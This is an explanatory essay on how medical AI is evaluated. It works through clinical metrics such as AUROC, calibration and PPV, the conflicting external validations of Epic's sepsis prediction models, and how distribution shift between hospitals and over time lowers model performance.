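# Why accuracy on static clinical datasets may not carry over to open clinical practice, and how realistic dynamic benchmarks could test it

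## What does accuracy on a fixed clinical dataset measure?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) mostly takes two forms. Predictive models use patient data, such as a scan or a set of blood results, to estimate a risk, such as the chance that a tumour is malignant or that the patient will die in hospital. Large language models (LLMs), trained on very large amounts of text, answer questions and carry out tasks in words. Before deploying a system in patient care, developers need some evidence that it works. They usually offer its score on a static dataset, a fixed collection of past cases with known answers used to test every system in the same way. Researchers disagree about how far such scores carry over to a working clinic. Some have instead built dynamic benchmarks, tests that change their cases over time or respond to what the system does.

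### How researchers build a static test

Researchers choose cases from an archive, discard those with unreadable images or too much missing data, and give each remaining case a label that will count as the correct answer, such as "malignant" or "developed sepsis" (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The label may come from a pathologist's report, a panel of doctors or a billing code. Developers then build the model on one part of the data and score it on the part they held out. *Development and validation of a patient-level model to predict dementia* describes a typical split, in which a random 75% of the people in each database were used to build the models and the other 25% to test them. Each person appeared only once, so nobody was in both groups.

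For an LLM, the test cases are more often questions. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical LLMs from the previous five years and found that 60% of the studies relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams. The most common of these, MedQA, pairs short written case histories with multiple-choice answers.

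Either way the score is an average. With n held-out cases,

score = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the data for case i, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ) the system's output and ℓ the marking rule. If ℓ gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is plain accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when this number is a sound estimate of something beyond the n cases. It is enough that the test cases played no part in making the model, that they are independent draws from a single population, and that there are plenty of them. The law of large numbers then justifies a step from the score to the system's average performance on further cases from that same population. So that is what a static score measures, when all goes well. Anything said about a different hospital, a different year or the health of patients needs further support.

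### What static tests are good for

Static tests spread for practical reasons. By the late 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, had spent years funding AI projects that had not delivered what they promised, and it wanted a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it fixed a concrete problem, shared the data and scored every entry on cases the entrants had not seen.

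Reusing a fixed dataset saves time and money. Collecting data is slow and costly, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, and most practitioners cannot gather a fresh sample for every model they want to try. A fixed test is also repeatable, so different teams can compare results. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends this shared format, with a secret held-out set and impartial organisers, as a guard against error, but warns that fields which adopt it tend to chase one accuracy figure at the expense of everything else. Testing on archived scans also puts no patient at risk, and a model that cannot sort them can be rejected before it is used on a ward.

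Model rankings seem to carry over to new data better than accuracy scores do. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using the original method, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* concludes from results like this that benchmark rankings can apply elsewhere, but accuracy figures can't. If the same holds in medicine, a static test is a better reason for preferring model A to model B than for expecting 94% accuracy on the ward. But this evidence comes from photographs, and the same essay finds that rankings are less stable on LLM benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can reorder the leaders.

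### One ordinary consultation

A visit to a doctor differs from a test case because the doctor has to decide what information to gather. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle in which the clinician gathers information, interprets it and forms a working diagnosis, then repeats these steps. Suppose a woman of 58 tells her general practitioner (GP) that she is tired, and mentions a cough as she gets up to leave. No one has ordered blood tests or a scan. The GP has to decide which complaint matters, what to ask, and whether to test, refer or wait.

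GPs also have little time in each consultation. *The 'One in a Million' study* recorded 327 consultations with UK GPs, which lasted 12 minutes on average and covered between one and five problems each. *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations* found that GPs assessed more than one problem in 47.5% of 318 recorded UK consultations.

Doctors often end a visit without diagnosing a disease, and a dataset of cases with known answers will include few such patients. In *Symptomatic diagnoses in primary care*, Lehto, Kauppila and colleagues (2024) examined diagnosis codes from 503,001 GP visits in Vantaa, Finland, and found that in 13.5% of visits the doctor had entered only a symptom, such as abdominal pain or cough. They think the true share is higher because they had to exclude visits with no code. Danish studies found a share of about a third of patients, but they used a coding system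 that counts more complaints as symptoms.

The ADNEX model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant in women whom surgeons have already scheduled for an operation. By the time a woman enters such a dataset, clinicians have taken her complaint seriously, found the tumour, examined it and decided to operate. The model's task begins after several decisions that a GP would have had to make with much less information.

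### The usual measures

ADNEX is a good worked example because *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives its full results on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. The paper flagged a woman as high risk if the model estimated her chance of cancer at 10% or more. This gave 414 true positives (TP, cancer and flagged), 164 false positives (FP, no cancer but flagged), 296 true negatives (TN, no cancer and not flagged) and 20 false negatives (FN, cancer but not flagged).

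| Measure | In words | Formula | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of ill patients whom the test flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 414/434 = 95% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 296/460 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged patients who have the condition | TP / (TP + FP) | 414/578 = 72% |
| Accuracy | Share of all patients whom it sorts correctly | (TP + TN) / n | 710/894 = 79% |

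All four depend on where the threshold sits. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one:

AUROC = P(risk for a random ill patient > risk for a random healthy patient)

ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. This means that when each of the 434 women with cancer was paired with each of the 460 women without it, ADNEX ranked the woman with cancer higher in 91% of the 199,640 pairs. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

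Because only the order counts, AUROC can stay high while the risks themselves are badly off. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if someone divided every ADNEX risk by 100, so that even a woman who almost certainly had cancer fell below the threshold for major surgery, the AUROC would not move. Calibration covers this gap. It is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur: among patients with a predicted risk of x, a share x should have the condition, or

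P(ill | predicted risk = x) = x

Of ten patients with a predicted risk of 10%, one should turn out to be ill. A rough check is to divide the number of observed cases by the sum of the predicted risks. For ADNEX, the predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers and there were 434, a ratio of 1.23. The model was very good at ranking women by risk, but on average it underestimated that risk.

None of these figures settles whether surgeons should use the model, since a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation are not equally bad. A 10% threshold implies a willingness to perform up to nine needless major operations for each one that treats a cancer. Net benefit puts that exchange rate into the sum. For a threshold t,

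net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

which comes to 0.44 for ADNEX. Giving every woman the major operation, with no model at all, comes to 0.43. The model wins, narrowly, and nobody could have worked out the margin from an AUROC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues say flatly that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

### Why the share of ill patients matters

Sensitivity describes patients who are already known to be ill. A doctor looking at a flagged patient does not know that yet, and wants the PPV. Write p for the prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the condition. Then

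PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to 1,000 people, half of whom are ill, it flags 450 of the 500 ill people and 50 of the 500 healthy ones. Of its 500 flags, 450 are correct, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 90%. If only 2% of the 1,000 people are ill, the same test flags 18 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of those 116 flags are correct, so the PPV is about 16%.

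The same test is 90% accurate in both groups. In the low-prevalence group, flagging nobody would be 98% accurate, which is one reason to distrust accuracy when a condition is rare. The mix of cases in a dataset depends on how its makers assembled it. Nearly half the women in the ADNEX study had cancer, since all of them were awaiting surgery. Doctors outside specialist centres can also use the model to decide whom to refer. If only one in ten of the tumours they saw were malignant, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the PPV would fall from 72% to about 23%. In practice sensitivity and specificity may change too, because milder or earlier disease is harder to spot.

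### From held-out cases to randomised trials

Internal validation is the type of test furthest from real care. It uses patients from the same source as those used to build the model, and mainly detects overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its own data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) show how large that effect can be in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. They built models to predict death after injury from samples of a big trial, deliberately adding ten meaningless predictors to four real ones, and scored each model on the same patients used to build it. With small samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for the full trial.

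External validation tests a model on patients from a place or period that played no part in building it. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) describes it as a test of whether a model works in other settings. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a widely used commercial sepsis model whose performance dropped substantially when outsiders tested it. Collins and colleagues dislike the word "validated" because readers take it as a seal of approval, when it may only mean that somebody ran a study, perhaps a small one with poor results.

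Both kinds of validation can rely on old records. In a prospective study, the researchers fix the model first and then collect cases as they arrive, so nobody can clean up the data with hindsight. Silent evaluation goes further by running the model on live patients in the hospital that plans to use it, while hiding the output from staff. This exposes the model to late results and missing fields without affecting anyone's treatment. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures like AUROC, but far fewer compared the model's outputs with what clinicians on site established about the patients.

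Only a randomised trial, which assigns patients or wards by chance to care with or without the system, directly estimates the system's effect on patients. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, explain that accuracy is no substitute because a model can keep predicting just as well after staff stop acting on its alerts. They also criticise conventional trials for taking a year or more, by which time the software's makers may have replaced the version tested.

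Most published studies of large language models in clinical medicine use exam-style tasks or simulated scenarios rather than real patient data. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025, of which 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 used real patient data. Of the studies that used real patient data, 19 were prospective randomised trials. The evidence for products already on sale also varies widely. For software that reads eye images, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found a randomised trial for LumineticsCore, only retrospective studies for several other products, and no peer-reviewed evidence for DeepDee.

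### The inference, premise by premise

A hospital that adopts a system because of its score on a static dataset is making an argument, stated or not. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing from the theory of psychological testing, describe the general form of such arguments as a measurement plus a set of assumptions that together yield a conclusion. The clinical argument rests on four assumptions.

1. The test cases resemble the cases the system will meet.
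2. The labels are right.
3. The task in the test is the task in the clinic.
4. Users act on the output in the way the evaluation assumed.

If all four hold, the system should do about as well in care as it did in the test. The argument fails if even one of them is weak.

The assumption that statisticians have studied most is that future cases will resemble the test cases. It can fail when prevalence, scanners, treatments or the patients themselves change. Researchers use the term distribution shift for any such difference between a model's original data and the data it is used on.

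The labels in a clinical dataset depend on conventions, so a change in definition can make a correct prediction wrong even if the patient's condition stays the same. In 2016, international guidelines redefined sepsis, replacing criteria based on signs of inflammation with criteria based on organ failure. Fosset and colleagues note that models built on the old definition then performed erratically against the new one.

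For LLMs, the most doubtful assumption is that the test and clinical practice involve the same task. Alaa and colleagues use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. The US medical licensing exam checks that a human candidate has the basic knowledge to begin practising, and it has been refined over decades of observing human doctors. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to think that a pass means the same thing for a language model. They call benchmarks indispensable, but want each one to come with a stated claim and evidence for it from hospital data.

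Accuracy on a fixed dataset also doesn't measure how users respond to a model. Software that spots polyps during bowel examinations had done well on detection measures, but Reinke and colleagues cite a randomised trial in community practice in which it did not help doctors find more adenomas, the growths that can turn into cancer. It also added irrelevant findings and made the procedure longer. In other cases, a model can appear to lose accuracy because staff are making good use of it. If a warning prompts early treatment and the patient never falls ill, the warning counts as a false alarm in the record.

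## Why have tests of one company's sepsis models disagreed?

Epic Systems makes electronic health record (EHR) software, which hospitals use to store patient data and order tests and drugs. Since 2018 the company has also supplied a model within that software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. About every 15 minutes, the model produces a score from 0 to 100, and any score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alert. Hundreds of US hospitals have used it, and several research groups have tested it or its 2022 successor. The overall AUROCs they found range from 0.47, which is no better than guessing, to 0.94. Part of this spread is because the second version is better than the first, and much of the rest comes from how each group set up its test.

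### Version 1 at Michigan

According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis during their stay.

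A miss matters less if a doctor has already spotted the problem. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the 1,709 missed patients still received antibiotics in time, meaning before onset or within three hours after it. Staff treated the other 680 or so late or not at all. The model flagged another 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, about a fifth of those who most needed an alert. The researchers gave the 183 as evidence of low sensitivity, while Epic's statement, which Jercich quotes, described them as patients "who otherwise might have been missed". Both readings are fair, but the model flagged 6,971 patients in all, or about 38 for each of the 183.

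Epic also objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to look at many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. The AUROC would still have been 0.63, because it does not depend on the threshold.

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, offered a better explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently, and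 that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

A result from another hospital supports Singh. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of version 1 that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The same evaluation reported 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after the alerts went live. Dutta and colleagues give the mortality result little weight because it came from a before-and-after comparison, and staff on the lookout for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases.

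### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

Suppose a doctor suspects at noon that a patient is developing sepsis, and orders blood cultures and an antibiotic in the EHR. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so the patient's next score goes up. At two o'clock, lab results show that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before two o'clock will credit the model with an early warning, although the doctor had suspected sepsis since noon.

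This is called label leakage, which means that the inputs contain traces of the answer. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suggested that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". A doctor who receives an alert based on such data already suspects sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

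| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 does not measure early warning, because it includes scores from after the patient had become septic. The 0.62 is consistent with the 2021 result from the same hospital. For the last row, Kamran and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate blood test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

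Leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but none of the clinicians' orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. By rough subtraction, 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop may come from having to predict earlier with less data, and about 0.06 from its reliance on orders. The split is uncertain because nursing scores may also partly reflect the staff's worry.

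The AUROC also depended on the type of order. It was 0.53 when the researchers counted only scores from before the blood culture order, and 0.61 when they counted only scores from before the fluid order. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so a culture order is a stronger sign of sepsis than a fluid order. However much of version 1's measured accuracy came from leakage, before clinicians had begun to act it could not pick out the patients who would become septic.

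### Version 2 at four health systems

The second version of Epic's sepsis model replaced the original regression formula with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. They defined sepsis using Sepsis-3, the 2016 definition that requires organ dysfunction. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

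| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV, per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV, per prediction, for sepsis within four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Median length of stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An AUROC of 0.82 and a PPV of 13% may look hard to reconcile, but the low PPV follows from the other figures. Michigan's sensitivity was 0.60, its specificity 0.83 and its prevalence 0.041, so

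PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 0.13

The model flagged about 807 of Michigan's 1,345 sepsis cases and raised false alarms for about 5,320 of the 31,297 encounters without sepsis.

Michigan's true sepsis rate was 5.9% rather than 4.1%. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores are erratic. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and left out patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Those patients got no usable warning, and if they count as misses, the model's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%.

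Version 2 seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the site.

One weakness is that staff could see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of what makes a case count as Sepsis-3, so the alert can help make the model's prediction correct. Wong and colleagues point out that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to version 2. This is somewhat reassuring, but all four sites had used version 1 alerts until then, so the earlier rates also came from wards with alerts.

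The hospitals kept version 1 running in the background, so the two versions could be compared on the same patients with the same label. Version 2 scored higher at every site. But version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the upper figure is higher than any Epic had claimed for it. Version 1 performed respectably at some of these hospitals after scoring 0.63 on Michigan's inpatients in 2021, but the patients and the definition of sepsis were different.

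### Four choices that move the score

Two other studies of version 2 help separate the causes of the disagreement, because each scored the model in more than one way. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system with nine acute care hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a smaller system in the Boston area. Together with Kamran and colleagues' study, they show how the AUROC changes when one evaluation choice changes and the model stays the same.

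| Choice | Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Version 2, Mass General Brigham: CDC, Sepsis-3 or Medicare definition | 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 |
| Cut-off time | Version 1, Michigan: before sepsis criteria, or before treatment orders | 0.62 or 0.47 |
| Unit of analysis | Version 2, Tufts: one score per stay, or repeated scores during it | 0.86 or 0.62 |
| Patient mix | Version 2, Mass General Brigham, Sepsis-3: all encounters, or only patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.89 or 0.75 |

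### Who counts as septic, and from when

The three sepsis definitions at Mass General Brigham identify different patients. Medicare's requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Sepsis-3 requires organ dysfunction in patients whose clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the CDC's adds a requirement for sustained antibiotic treatment. Among the same encounters, Dutta and colleagues counted 2,366 cases under the Medicare definition, 3,881 under the CDC's and 5,832 under Sepsis-3.

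The hospitals had trained their copy of the model on Sepsis-3, yet its AUROC was highest for the Medicare definition. Timing may be the reason, since a later onset gives the model more data. The typical onset came 1.7 hours after arrival under the CDC definition, 4.1 hours under Sepsis-3 and 5.8 hours under Medicare's, and the AUROCs rise in the same order. Three data points are weak evidence, but changing the label usually changes the cut-off time as well, and a fair comparison would need to keep one of them fixed. The definitions rank differently by PPV, which was 11.4% for Sepsis-3, 6.8% for Medicare's and 5.9% for the CDC's.

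Even studies that use the Sepsis-3 definition apply it differently. Wong and colleagues measured organ dysfunction with a full scoring system, while Tuttle and colleagues used its short bedside version. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) state the effect of such differences in their title: *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*.

Dutta and colleagues dated the onset of Sepsis-3 to the culture or the antibiotics, which weakens one of their more encouraging results. They found no loss of AUROC when they counted only predictions made before the orders for cultures and intravenous antibiotics, and they contrast this with version 1's large drop at Michigan. But they were already excluding predictions made after about that point, so the restriction removed little. When they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC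 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of that fall may come from a change in which patients remained, since a summary measure of the model's precision improved. The small drops at Wong and colleagues' four sites are better evidence that version 2 has less of a leakage problem.

Sepsis-3 also leaves out any septic patient whom nobody tested and treated, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. A warning would help these patients most, but if the model flags one of them, the flag counts as a false alarm.

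### How easy patients raise the AUROC

At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits where the patient went home without being admitted. Only 0.3% of those 135,163 visits involved sepsis. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis, and AUROC counts that pair as much as a difficult one.

Imagine 1,000 people in hospital beds, 100 of whom develop sepsis. The model ranks the septic patient higher in 75% of the 90,000 possible pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. Now add 3,000 emergency patients who go home, none of them septic, and suppose the model ranks them below the septic patients 95% of the time. If w is the share of non-septic people who are in hospital beds, then

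AUROC for everyone = w × 0.75 + (1 − w) × 0.95

With w = 900/3,900, this comes to 0.90. The model is no better at sorting the people in beds than before, and its PPV may fall. If it flags 60 of the 100 septic patients and 225 of the 900 others in beds, its PPV is 21%. If it also flags 60 of the 3,000 who go home, its PPV drops to 17%.

The invented numbers are close to the real ones. Dutta and colleagues' AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters, 0.92 for patients who went home from the emergency department and 0.75 for those admitted from it. The gap was larger under the CDC definition, with an AUROC of 0.85 overall and 0.69 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The same effect probably helps explain the differences among Wong and colleagues' sites. The two with the highest AUROCs, Emory and MetroHealth, had a median stay of about five hours, so most of their encounters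 must have been short emergency visits.

The AUROC of 0.89 still applies to a hospital that wants to screen everyone who arrives at the emergency department, since many of those patients are easy to classify. Dutta and colleagues think the model is most useful there. For patients already admitted, a hospital should expect an AUROC nearer 0.75. In intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.76.

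### One score per stay, or one every 15 minutes

A model that updates every 15 minutes produces dozens of scores for each patient (the median at Michigan was 93). Most researchers reduce these to one score per stay, usually the highest, and check whether it crossed the threshold before sepsis began. But nurses and doctors deal with alerts one at a time, and for each one they have to decide whether the patient needs attention now.

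The two approaches gave very different results at Tufts. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5% when scored once per stay, or about six false alarms for each correct one. Tuttle and colleagues then scored it hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. They took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

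Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring a model once per stay makes it look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, they had used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which discards any false alarms from earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they used the highest score from the whole stay. But patients without sepsis stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, so most had little time to set off a false alarm. Choosing which scores to count also requires knowing when sepsis began, which nobody on the ward knows in advance.

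Another problem with hour-by-hour scoring is that the result depends on how far ahead the researcher looks. In Wong and colleagues' data, half of the correct first alerts at Michigan came more than 7.3 hours before onset. A four-hour rule counts each of those as a false alarm, even though a doctor might be glad of the extra time. When Wong and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if sepsis followed at any point in the stay, the PPV of a single prediction rose from 2–4% to 13–26%. Their AUROCs for single predictions, 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours, were also well above the 0.62 at Tufts, which had not retrained the model on its own patients. The hourly method also compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, which may be a harder task.

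The apparent workload depends heavily on the time window. Staff at Wong and colleagues' sites would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores for each case of sepsis that began within four hours, 21 to 35 for each case within 12 hours, and 4 to 8 for each case at any later point in the stay. Healthcare Innovation reported that version 1 had needed 109 checks per case within four hours in the 2021 Michigan study. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of about 60% would reasonably balance useful alerts against wasted effort. Version 2's PPV at Mass General Brigham never exceeded 50%, even at high thresholds that few patients reached.

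Hospitals often cope with frequent alerts by muting repeats for some hours. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute cut the number of alerts substantially but left the PPV low. At Tufts, muting lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later become septic, start the mute and block later, well-timed alerts.

### The pooled results and Epic's reply

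*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside evaluations of seven Epic models. For the sepsis model, it pools 11 sets of results from three studies, giving an AUROC of 0.65. The individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range.

The 11 results are weaker evidence than 11 independent results would be, because nine come from a single study of networked hospitals and the other two come from the Michigan studies, which drew on the same hospital over overlapping periods. Patel and colleagues also had to choose one number from each study. They took 0.62 from Kamran and colleagues, but a different cut-off would have given 0.87 or 0.47.

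Another Epic model, the deterioration index, warns that a patient may die or need intensive care. Its pooled AUROC was 0.79, close to the figure of about 0.80 that Epic had reported. The end-of-life model fell further short of Epic's figure, with 0.76 against 0.89. Patient mix may account for some of that gap. The model scored 0.71 and 0.73 in the two studies that included only cancer patients, and 0.82 in the third study, which covered older adults in general.

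Epic told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the analysis mostly covers its first-generation models. It added that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and pointed to the results from the four health systems. Epic is correct about sepsis, because all three pooled studies tested version 1. The 0.65 figure therefore doesn't show how well version 2 performs, but it is still relevant to the more than 100 organisations that, according to Wong and colleagues, were using version 1 in August 2025.

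The benefit of local retraining is harder to judge. All four of Wong and colleagues' sites had retrained the model, yet catching the same share of cases still required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Tufts used the model without retraining it and got a per-stay AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range from the four sites that had retrained it. None of these studies ran both the retrained and the standard model on the same patients.

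## Why do models lose accuracy when hospitals, patients or years change?

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace this problem to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which failed on data from elsewhere. They argue that doctors should expect any model to do worse at a new site, meaning another hospital or the same hospital at a later date. Developers fit a model to data from one place and time, and those data reflect local patients, machines and habits as well as disease.

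### Three ways the data can change

Write x for the data a model receives about a patient and y for the label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the mix of patients and measurements, P(y | x) is the chance of illness given the measurements, P(y) is the prevalence of illness, and P(x | y) describes how ill and healthy patients appear in the data. A distribution shift is any change in P(x, y), the joint distribution of measurements and illness. The part that changes determines which metric gets worse.

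Suppose a hospital that treats mostly frail people over 80 adopts a model built at a general hospital to predict death after surgery. The mix of patients, P(x), is different, but the risk for a given kind of patient may be the same. If it is, and the model's predicted risks were right for every kind of patient, the model stays calibrated. Its AUROC probably falls, because there are few fit 30-year-olds to rank below everyone else. If the original data included few frail patients, the model's predicted risks for them may be wrong, which would make calibration worse too. Image quality can also vary. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* found considerable drops in performance on poor images and on patients with other illnesses.

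A change in prevalence does different damage. Take a model built in a specialist clinic where 40% of patients are ill, and use it in a screening clinic where 5% are. If the illness looks the same in both places, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC don't change. PPV falls, as it would for ADNEX outside specialist centres, and calibration suffers too. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* explains that Bayes' rule can correct the predicted risks without a new model. With p for prevalence,

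new odds = old odds × [p_new / (1 − p_new)] / [p_old / (1 − p_old)]

A patient with a predicted risk of 80% has odds of 4. A drop in prevalence from 40% to 5% multiplies those odds by 0.079, lowering them to 0.32, or a risk of 24%.

The hardest change to correct is in P(y | x), the probability of a label given a patient's measurements. The 2016 redefinition of sepsis caused such a change for older models. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe an international project whose centres grade the same scan differently. This kind of change worsens calibration, and it also lowers AUROC if it alters which patients count as most at risk. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution, though relabelling some or all of the cases may help.

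They also suggest working out which changes to expect by asking whether editing the image would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the biopsy result, because the cancer affects how the mole looks. In this case, a clinic that sees more cancer has a prevalence shift. But editing the photograph could change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", so a model trained on such verdicts may fail where dermatologists judge differently.

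Several changes often happen together. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that separates changes in prevalence from changes in the images. A hospital needs to know what kind of change has occurred to decide how to respond.

### A model that recognises the hospital

Suppose researchers pool 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, where 40% show pneumonia, with 1,000 from hospital B, where 5% do. A model that has learned only to tell the hospitals apart gives every scan from A the same high risk score and every scan from B the same low one. The pool contains 450 ill patients and 1,550 healthy ones, which makes 697,500 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The model ranks 380,000 pairs (400 × 950) correctly because the ill patient is from A and the healthy one is from B. It ranks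 30,000 pairs (50 × 600) incorrectly because the reverse is true. In the remaining 287,500 pairs, both patients are from the same hospital and have the same score, so each pair counts as half a correct ranking.

AUROC = (380,000 + 0.5 × 287,500) / 697,500 = 0.75

Within either hospital every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model cannot detect pneumonia at all, yet its pooled score looks respectable.

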